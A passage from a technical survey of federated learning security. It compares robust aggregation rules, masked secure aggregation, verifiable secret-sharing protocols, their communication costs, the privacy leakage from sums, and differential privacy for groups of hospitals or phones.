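An earlier protocol, RoFL, limits both the largest entry and the overall length of each update in this way. NoV, by Xing and colleagues, builds on RoFL. It compares each participant's model with the global model from the previous round, so it needs no clean dataset and no comparison between participants. Its filter examines the layers of the network separately and combines several criteria.

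Xing and colleagues added these criteria because an attacker can adapt to a simple limit. In a projected gradient descent attack, a participant trains a harmful model and, after each step, moves it back to the nearest point within the limit. The resulting update passes the test while doing as much harm as the limit allows. Xing and colleagues say that checks based only on distance or cosine similarity are much less effective against such attacks when participants' data differ, and report that NoV's filter withstood the attack in tests on two datasets.

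The 2026 protocol in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* extends proofs to the published average, as described earlier.

### Comparing or limiting

The example with seven participants shows what each approach can and cannot do. The honest updates are again 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9, which average 6.4. The two attackers send either 90 or 10, and the permitted limit is 10.

| Rule | Result if attackers send 90 | Result if attackers send 10 |
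|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 30.3 | 7.4 |
| Krum | 6 | 9 |
| Krum after mixing | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| Median | 8 | 8 |
| Average of updates within the limit | 6.4 | 7.4 |

When the attackers send 10, Krum does worse than the plain average. The two false updates are close to each other and to the honest 9, so the 9 gets the lowest score. This single small example shows that coordinated attackers can exploit a rule that rewards closeness.

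Comparing updates doesn't require anyone to know in advance how large an honest update should be or which direction it should point. A comparison can exclude an update that is within every limit but points the wrong way, and the tests of BREA and RFLPA show that it can stop crude attacks that destroy an ordinary average. However, it can penalize honest participants with unusual data. If one of the five honest updates were 30 instead of 9, Krum would give it a very high score in every round. The hospital could avoid this only by sending an update that does not reflect its patients.

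Limiting the length of each update to B is fairer in this respect. A hospital whose update is too long can shorten it without changing its direction and still take part. Nobody needs to see distances either, so the selection reveals only who has passed. But if f of the n participants are attackers who all push in the same direction, they can add a vector of length fB/n to the average in every round. With 12 attackers among 40 participants, this is 0.3B. Honest updates usually get shorter as training progresses, so a fixed limit gives attackers increasing influence relative to everyone else.

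Egger and Bitar tested no rule that only limits each update, so their results do not settle the dispute. The results do, however, weaken the assumption that the smallest attacks are the most dangerous to rules that compare updates. Multi-Krum reached 86 per cent under the "a little is enough" attack, but only about 50 per cent under the two attacks that pushed directly against the honest updates.

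For a group of hospitals with different patients, limiting every entry and the overall length of each update is the better starting point. A protocol that measures distances modulo a prime also needs the limit on entries, because attackers could otherwise submit large values that go undetected. If the hospitals expect coordinated attacks, they can also compare updates, preferably with mixing, but this reveals the distances and excludes some honest updates.

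## Cost and protection compared with plain secure aggregation

Verifiable sharing multiplies traffic because, in the basic scheme, a dealer sends every participant a share the same size as the update. Plain secure aggregation also reveals only the sum, but each participant sends its update once, masked by random numbers that cancel when a server adds everything up. Bonawitz and colleagues published the standard version of this protocol in 2017. The extra traffic of verifiable sharing is justified only if a group needs protection that masking cannot give.

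### Masks that cancel

Each pair of participants i and j uses a key exchange to agree on a short random number, the seed aᵢⱼ. A pseudorandom generator, PRG, expands the seed into a mask of d numbers, which one of the two adds to its update and the other subtracts. Participant i also adds a private mask, expanded from a seed bᵢ of its own. So and colleagues write the masked update as

yᵢ = wᵢ + PRG(bᵢ) + Σ_{j>i} PRG(aᵢⱼ) − Σ_{j<i} PRG(aⱼᵢ).

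In the first example with four participants, the calculation modulo 101 could look like this:

| Participant | Update | Private mask | Pairwise masks | Masked update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 17 | +30 +55 +70 | 83 |
| 2 | 96 (for −5) | 64 | −30 +12 +81 | 21 |
| 3 | 9 | 33 | −55 −12 +40 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | −70 −81 −40 | 20 |
| Sum | 20 | 18 | 0 | 38 |

The server adds the masked updates and gets 38. Before sending its update, each participant had split its private seed into Shamir shares and given one to each of the other participants. The server collects enough shares to recover the private seeds, subtracts the private masks and gets the correct sum, 20.

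Suppose participant 4 drops out before sending its masked update. The other three masked updates add up to 18, or 5 after the private masks are removed, but their pairwise masks with participant 4 no longer cancel. The server requests shares of participant 4's pairwise secrets, recomputes the masks 70, 81 and 40, and subtracts them. This leaves 16, the sum of the other three updates.

The private mask protects a participant that was slow but had not dropped out. Suppose participant 4's masked update arrives after the server has recovered that participant's pairwise masks. The server can remove the pairwise masks, but the private mask remains, so it gets 9 instead of the actual update value of 4. For each participant, the server may recover either the pairwise secrets or the private seed, but never both.

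The participants secret-share only seeds and keys, which are about 32 bytes long whatever the size of the model. With 100 participants, each one sends two shares to each of the other 99, a total of about 6.3 kilobytes. The masked update of a model with one million parameters takes 4 megabytes at 32 bits per number, so the shares add little to what each participant sends.

### Safeguards against a dishonest server

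A dishonest server can tell some participants that participant 4 has dropped out and others that it is still present. The first group then reveals shares of participant 4's pairwise secrets, and the second reveals shares of participant 4's private seed. If the server gets enough shares of both, it can read participant 4's update.

The threshold limits this attack. Let k participants hold shares of each secret, with c of them colluding with the server. Colluders supply both kinds of share and honest holders only one, so the server can obtain at most k + c shares in all. It needs t + 1 of each kind, and the attack is impossible if

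2(t + 1) > k + c.

*Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026) describes a version with further safeguards. The server commits to one list of public keys, and participants check the keys they receive against it. Participants also sign statements that they are taking part, and release shares only after enough others have acknowledged them. This makes it harder for the server to invent participants or show different lists of keys to different people. The setup must still be honest, because a server that registered fake participants at the start could group a real participant only with fake ones.

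In this version, each participant shares masks and seeds with only a few neighbours. The tests used k = 5, 9 and 11 neighbours for 10, 40 and 70 participants, with thresholds of 3, 5 and 6 shares. In all three cases, 2(t + 1) is only one more than k, so by the formula above a server colluding with one neighbour could recover both secrets. This is an inference from the published settings. The signatures do not prevent this attack, because an honest neighbour gets no proof that a participant has really dropped out. A threshold of 8 of 11 shares would withstand up to four colluding neighbours and still allow three to drop out.

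None of these safeguards guarantees a result. The round ends if the server or too many participants stop responding. A Byzantine participant can also add the wrong masks or submit a false share of a private seed, which turns the recovered sum into random numbers. Feldman's commitments would expose false seed shares with little overhead, because a seed is only one number. They are also safe here because a random seed, unlike a model weight, is impossible to guess.

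The server cannot examine the updates either. In the example, participant 4 could submit 90 instead of 4 and the server would receive only another random-looking number. Rajabi and Toorani have participants shorten long updates before masking them, but nobody can check that they do, and Rajabi and Toorani do not claim that the protocol withstands poisoning.

Other single-server protocols add such checks without sharing whole updates. In *Fault Tolerant and Malicious Secure Federated Learning*, by Karakoç, Küpçü and Önen, participants encrypt their updates so that the server can decrypt only the sum. If a participant drops out, the others jointly encrypt a zero in its place. The strongest of the paper's three protocols, FULLSA3, is designed for malicious participants and a malicious server, and requires a zero-knowledge proof that every entry of an update is within an agreed range. A group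 that only wants to limit the size of updates therefore does not need verifiable sharing of the updates themselves.

### The traffic of one hundred participants

Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues give formulas for the traffic of their protocol, ByzSecAgg, and of BREA. In the notation used here, a participant in BREA sends

nd + n(n − 1)/2

numbers per round: whole shares for the others, its aggregate share, and its results for the distances between updates. In ByzSecAgg, which cuts updates into K sub-vectors, it sends

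2nd/K + 3n(n − 1)/2.

The factor of 2 comes from the second round of sharing, which the distances require. For n = 100, d = 1,000,000, f = t = 10 and D = 20, the largest permitted K is 20. The table compares both protocols with masking.

| Per round | Masking | ByzSecAgg | BREA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers each participant sends | about 1 million | 10,014,850 | 100,004,950 |
| The same at 32 bits | 4 MB | 40 MB | 400 MB |
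| The same at 256 bits | not needed | 320 MB | 3.2 GB |
| Commitments from all participants | none | 9,800 | 1 billion |
| The same at 32 bits | none | 39 kB | 4 GB |
| The same at 256 bits | none | 314 kB | 32 GB |

The formula for BREA includes t commitments per parameter, but Feldman's check requires t + 1, so the correct total is 1.1 billion commitments. Only the 256-bit rows describe a secure protocol, because shares must be as long as the order of the commitment group. Masking uses no such group, so it can stay at 32 bits. Excluding commitments, a participant therefore sends about 80 times as much data with ByzSecAgg as with masking, and about 800 times as much with BREA.

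How much this matters depends on connection speed. At 20 megabits per second, a plausible upload speed for a phone, a masked update takes under two seconds to send, ByzSecAgg's messages take about two minutes, and BREA's take more than 20 minutes. For two hospitals with gigabit connections, ByzSecAgg's 320 megabytes would take less than three seconds. With BREA, each hospital would also have to download 32 gigabytes of commitments, which would take more than four minutes.

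The server, by contrast, receives less data than with masking if participants can connect to each other directly. With masking it receives 100 updates, or 400 megabytes. In ByzSecAgg it needs only about 2.9 million numbers, or 93 megabytes, because the participants have already added their shares. But phones usually cannot connect to each other directly, so the server would have to relay all the shares, which total about 32 gigabytes for ByzSecAgg and 320 gigabytes for BREA.

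Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues calculated these figures and did not time either protocol, but the number of exponentiations gives a rough idea of the computing time. To check its shares, each participant computes about 10 million exponentiations in ByzSecAgg and at least 100 million in BREA. At an assumed 50 microseconds per exponentiation on one processor core, this takes about eight minutes in ByzSecAgg and at least 83 minutes in BREA. Using several cores and computing many exponentiations together would shorten both times considerably.

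A protocol that only needs sums can shrink its shares by packing several parameters into each 256-bit number. With q = 1,024 and entries between −1 and 1, each participant adds 1,024 to every scaled entry so that none is negative. The sum of 100 such entries is at most 204,800, which fits into 18 bits. A group with an order slightly above 2^252 can therefore fit 14 entries in each number, and 100 complete shares take 229 megabytes instead of 3.2 gigabytes. Packing follows from the arithmetic and is not part of BREA. It does not work with BREA's distance calculations, because squaring a packed number mixes its entries. Dealers would also have to prove that each entry is in range, because an oversized one would spill into the next.

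### What EByFTVeS sends through consensus

In the published pseudocode of EByFTVeS, complete requests cross the network three times. Each request contains n encrypted shares and t + 1 commitments per parameter. Dealers send the requests to everyone, participants pass them to the primary in their collections, and the primary sends all the collections back to everyone. Only the prepare and commit phases use short digests.

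The next table shows the traffic when each dealer shares one update of a million parameters, with 256-bit numbers and t = f. The figures apply when the participants and the primary each stop collecting once they reach the minimum number.

| Traffic in the whole group | n = 4, f = 1 | n = 40, f = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one request | 192 MB | 1.7 GB |
| Dealers send requests to everyone | 2.3 GB | 2.7 TB |
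| Participants send collections to the primary | 1.7 GB | 1.8 TB |
| Primary sends the collections to everyone | 5.2 GB | 49 TB |
| Total | 9.2 GB | 54 TB |
| Total if collections contain only digests | 2.3 GB | 2.7 TB |

In the larger group, the primary sends each participant 27 collections of 27 requests, so the same request may arrive 27 times. The aggregate shares later follow the same route, adding another 1.5 gigabytes in the group of four. Masking would take 16 megabytes with four participants and one server.

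The collections can list a 32-byte digest of each request instead of the request itself. If a participant sees a digest for a request it has not received, it can ask the others for a copy, which at least one honest participant will have. Using digests removes about three-quarters of the traffic in the group of four and 95 per cent in the group of 40.

A dealer could also send each participant only the commitments, that participant's share, and digests of the other shares. In the group of 40, this would reduce what each dealer sends from 67 to about 19 gigabytes. Most of the 19 gigabytes is commitments, which vector commitments would nearly eliminate, leaving about 1.2 gigabytes of shares, one for each of the 39 recipients. These savings are calculated from the pseudocode, and a real design would also need a rule for dealers that withhold a share and send only its digest.

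### The timing comparison with MASCOT

Li and colleagues describe EByFTVeS as more efficient than the leading alternatives. They base this on a comparison with MASCOT, a general protocol for computing with secret data. Three parties, representing power supply, energy and ecology, each contribute a figure for carbon emissions, and the protocol computes the total. The tests used simulated data for several districts of a Chinese city.

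| District | EByFTVeS | MASCOT |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0114 s | 655 s |
| B | 0.0086 s | 1,553 s |
| C | 0.0040 s | 520 s |
| D | 0.0221 s | 135 s |
| E | 0.0045 s | 194 s |
| F | 0.0173 s | 1,208 s |

EByFTVeS was between 6,000 and 180,000 times as fast as MASCOT, but the two protocols offer different protection. EByFTVeS requires f ≤ (n − 1)/3, so with three parties it tolerates no Byzantine participants. MASCOT is designed to protect an honest party even if the other two are malicious.

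The task also suits EByFTVeS because MASCOT uses a resource-intensive preparation phase to make secure multiplication possible, which a sum does not need. Li and colleagues do not say whether MASCOT's times include this phase. The times are also hard to explain by the amount of data, since district D was the slowest for EByFTVeS and the fastest for MASCOT.

The test gives little evidence about the cost of federated learning. Li and colleagues summed emissions figures rather than updates with a million parameters, and they ran the test on one server, where messages do not have to cross a real network. A more informative test would compare EByFTVeS with masking, BREA and ByzSecAgg, using the same model and at least four participants on separate machines.

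### What the sum still reveals

Masking and verifiable sharing both reveal the sum, and a sum of gradients can also expose training examples. If 40 participants each compute a gradient from three examples, the average is the gradient of one batch of 120 examples. The attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, which worked on batches of up to 128 photographs, should therefore also work on the average under the same favourable conditions. The attacker would recover the photographs but not learn which participant they came from.

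Small groups give weaker protection. With two participants, each can subtract its own update from the sum and read the other's. EByFTVeS can have this problem even with four participants, because a batch may contain only three dealers. If one of them is Byzantine, it can share zeros and tell a second dealer that it did so. The second dealer can then subtract its own update from the sum and read the third's. The protocol should therefore require enough accepted dealers to protect honest dealers' updates even if others collude.

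Observers can also estimate individual updates by comparing sums from different rounds. Suppose participants 1, 2 and 3 have updates 12, −5 and 9. Participants 1 and 2 take part in one round, 2 and 3 in the next, and 1 and 3 in a third, so the sums are 7, 4 and 21. If the updates stay the same, anyone can calculate participant 1's update as (7 + 21 − 4)/2 = 12. Real updates change from round to round, so this gives only an estimate, but it may be a good one late in training, when the model changes slowly. Keeping the same group throughout, or always adding and removing several participants together, makes this harder.

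With verifiable sharing, t + 1 participants can read every update by pooling their shares, without help from a server. With masking, participants who pool seed shares also need the masked updates, which only the server receives. However, a malicious server can also isolate one participant's gradient in the sum by sending all the others a model whose neurons never activate, so that their gradients are zero. Participants can prevent this by comparing a hash of the model before they train. In a group without a server, participants compute the model themselves, so this attack is impossible as long as they check the aggregate shares.

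With either method, someone who records the messages and breaks the encryption years later can read the old updates, because masking depends on a key exchange and EByFTVeS sends everyone's encrypted shares to the whole group. Pedersen's commitments hide an update permanently, but this helps little if the encryption around the shares is later broken. Groups with long-lived medical data should therefore use encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

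### What differential privacy adds

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn from the sum about one participant or one record. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two sets of inputs that differ in one participant and for any set of results S,

Pr[result in S with the participant] ≤ e^ε · Pr[result in S without it] + δ,

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. A small ε means that the result would have been almost as likely without the participant.

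To achieve this, each participant limits its update to a length B, and the protocol adds normally distributed noise to every entry of the sum. For ε below 1, a standard deviation of σB is enough, where

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε.

With δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε close to 1, σ is about 4.8. For a million parameters, the noise vector's length is typically √d · σB, or about 4,800B. Dividing by n gives its length in the average, which is 121B for 40 hospitals, 0.48B for 10,000 phones and 0.05B for 100,000. An honest average has length at most B, so the noise would be far larger than the average from 40 hospitals but would barely change the average from 100,000 phones.

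Hospitals can protect individual patients' records instead of whole hospitals. Each hospital limits the gradient of every record to length at most C and shares the sum. With 40 hospitals and 10,000 records each, the noise in the average gradient has length only about 0.012C. Whether they protect records or hospitals, the privacy loss accumulates over the rounds, so the noise must grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds to keep the same overall guarantee.

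Secure aggregation reduces the amount of this noise each participant must add. Because the server sees only the sum of the updates, each participant can add a small part of the noise instead of enough to protect its own update alone. Byzantine participants may add none and D others may drop out, so an honest participant should add noise with a variance of σ²B²/(n − f − D). For 40 participants with f = 13 and no dropouts, the total variance is at most 40/27 (about 1.5) times what is necessary.

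Differential privacy also requires updates to stay within the length limit B, but a Byzantine participant that exceeds it endangers mainly its own privacy. The risk to the others is that the oversized update poisons the model, and the proofs in the previous section can prevent such updates.

### Measured costs of newer designs

The table compares how much each participant uploads in four designs from 2026 that offer different kinds of protection. The figures are scaled to a model with one million parameters, on the assumption that traffic grows in proportion to model size.

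| Design | Upload per participant | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Masking for clinical EEG data | about 4.2 MB | logged traffic, 60,034 parameters |
| Two servers with linear tags | 8 MB | measured, 20,000 parameters |
| Majority votes in small clusters | at least 5.5 MB | estimate for a cluster of ten |
| End-to-end verifiable averaging | about 60 MB, without proofs | estimate from the size of the curve |
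| ByzSecAgg | 320 MB | formula, n = 100 |

Rajabi and Toorani simulated hospitals training a classifier to recognise abnormal recordings of brain activity (EEG). With 70 clients, their protocol for an honest but curious server took 49 seconds to aggregate updates over 100 rounds, compared with 814 seconds for the original scheme, in which every client shares masks with every other. Safeguards against a dishonest server raised the aggregation time to 76 seconds and added 13 per cent to the traffic. Client-side cryptography took about two seconds over the 100 rounds without the safeguards and under four with them, while local training took 337 seconds.

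Complete rounds took about 55 per cent longer than in unprotected federated learning, an increase far greater than the time logged for cryptography. Most of the delay probably comes from the simulation's extra communication stages. No client dropped out or cheated in the tests. The logs don't include the model's accuracy without protection, so it is unclear whether masking affected accuracy.

An optional notary lets clients check the server's sum. Each client sends the notary five short tags, each a weighted sum of the entries in its update, and the notary adds up the tags. The check nearly doubles the traffic because the server must also send the sum to every client. The weights are public before the server announces its result, so a dishonest server can look for a false sum that matches all five tags. Rajabi and Toorani therefore describe the method as a consistency check, not full protection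 against a malicious server.

*Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* hides the weights and the sum from each server and tolerates any number of dropouts, provided the two servers do not collude. A participant that colludes with one of them can reveal both the weights and the sum, and the design has no defence against poisoned updates. With 1,000 participants and 20,000 parameters, each participant needed 18 milliseconds of computing time per round and uploaded 156 kilobytes plus an eight-byte tag. The two servers needed 270 and 384 milliseconds.

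*TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026) is designed for small devices that connect to nearby edge servers, which report to a cloud server. Each device reduces its update to a vote of +1 or −1 per parameter. The devices in a cluster combine their votes by Shamir sharing, so that the edge server learns only the majority. An unprotected vote would take one bit per parameter. With protection, a device in a cluster of ten sends nine shares and two later messages per parameter, each at least four bits long, for a total of at least 44 bits. This rough count leaves out the preparation phase, yet it already exceeds the 32 bits per parameter of an ordinary masked update.

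The protocol corrects false shares by decoding, which requires the same number of additional participants as described earlier. The cloud learns nothing about an individual cluster's result, provided it does not collude with the edge servers. This guarantee does not rely on unproven cryptographic assumptions. Majority voting also limits poisoning, as in Giskard. If an edge server reports an invented result for its cluster, the protocol can only bound the damage.

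*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* lets anyone verify that the server excluded outliers by the agreed rule and averaged the remaining updates. The server sees every update unprotected, so participants have less privacy than they would with masking. The proofs take minutes to produce and check, and occupy hundreds of megabytes. In tests with six poisoning attacks on three datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points with this protocol, compared with 2.8 with the median and 4.1 with Krum. The protocol would suit hospitals that trust an operator with their updates but want to be able to audit its work.

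### Which approach suits which group

The table compares the approaches by type of fault. Its last column assumes the repairs from earlier sections, including hiding commitments, enough confirmations and checks on the aggregate shares.

| Fault | Masking | Masking with safeguards | Verifiable sharing with consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants drop out | Tolerated while enough seed shares arrive | Same | Tolerated while t + 1 correct aggregate shares arrive |
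| Server lies about who is present | Can expose an update | Prevented if few participants collude with it | No server |
| Server or primary stops responding | Round fails | Round fails | Others replace the primary |
| Participant sends false shares | Sum may be wrong | Sum may be wrong | Others detect and exclude them |
| Participant submits a poisoned update | Undetected | Undetected | Limited only with additional proofs |
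| Observers analyse the sum | Needs differential privacy | Same | Same |

Masking is the best choice when many phones take part, because phones have slow connections and drop out often, and a company usually runs the server. With so many participants, differential privacy also reduces accuracy only slightly. Google has used masking this way to train models on Android phones. If poisoning is a concern, range proofs like those of Karakoç and colleagues are more suitable than sending whole shares to thousands of other phones.

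A small group of institutions that trusts one operator to follow the protocol can also use masking, preferably with the safeguards. If the group wants to identify members that send bad shares or oversized updates, it can use a single-server protocol with verifiable sharing, such as NoV, which avoids the overhead of consensus. If it has two independent operators, it can use the dual-server design, which has even less overhead but does not check the updates.

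Verifiable sharing with consensus is worth the overhead for a small group of institutions that cannot agree on an operator and think a member might cheat. The group needs at least four members, fast connections and a model of moderate size. It should also have enough members that the sum of the honest updates does not reveal too much about any one update.

There is little practical experience with such groups. Li and colleagues ran their experiments on one server, Rajabi and Toorani simulated their hospitals on a single computer, and the costs given for ByzSecAgg come from calculations. A pilot between real institutions would have to measure what these studies leave out, above all how long a round takes when connections are slow and a member deliberately delays its messages.
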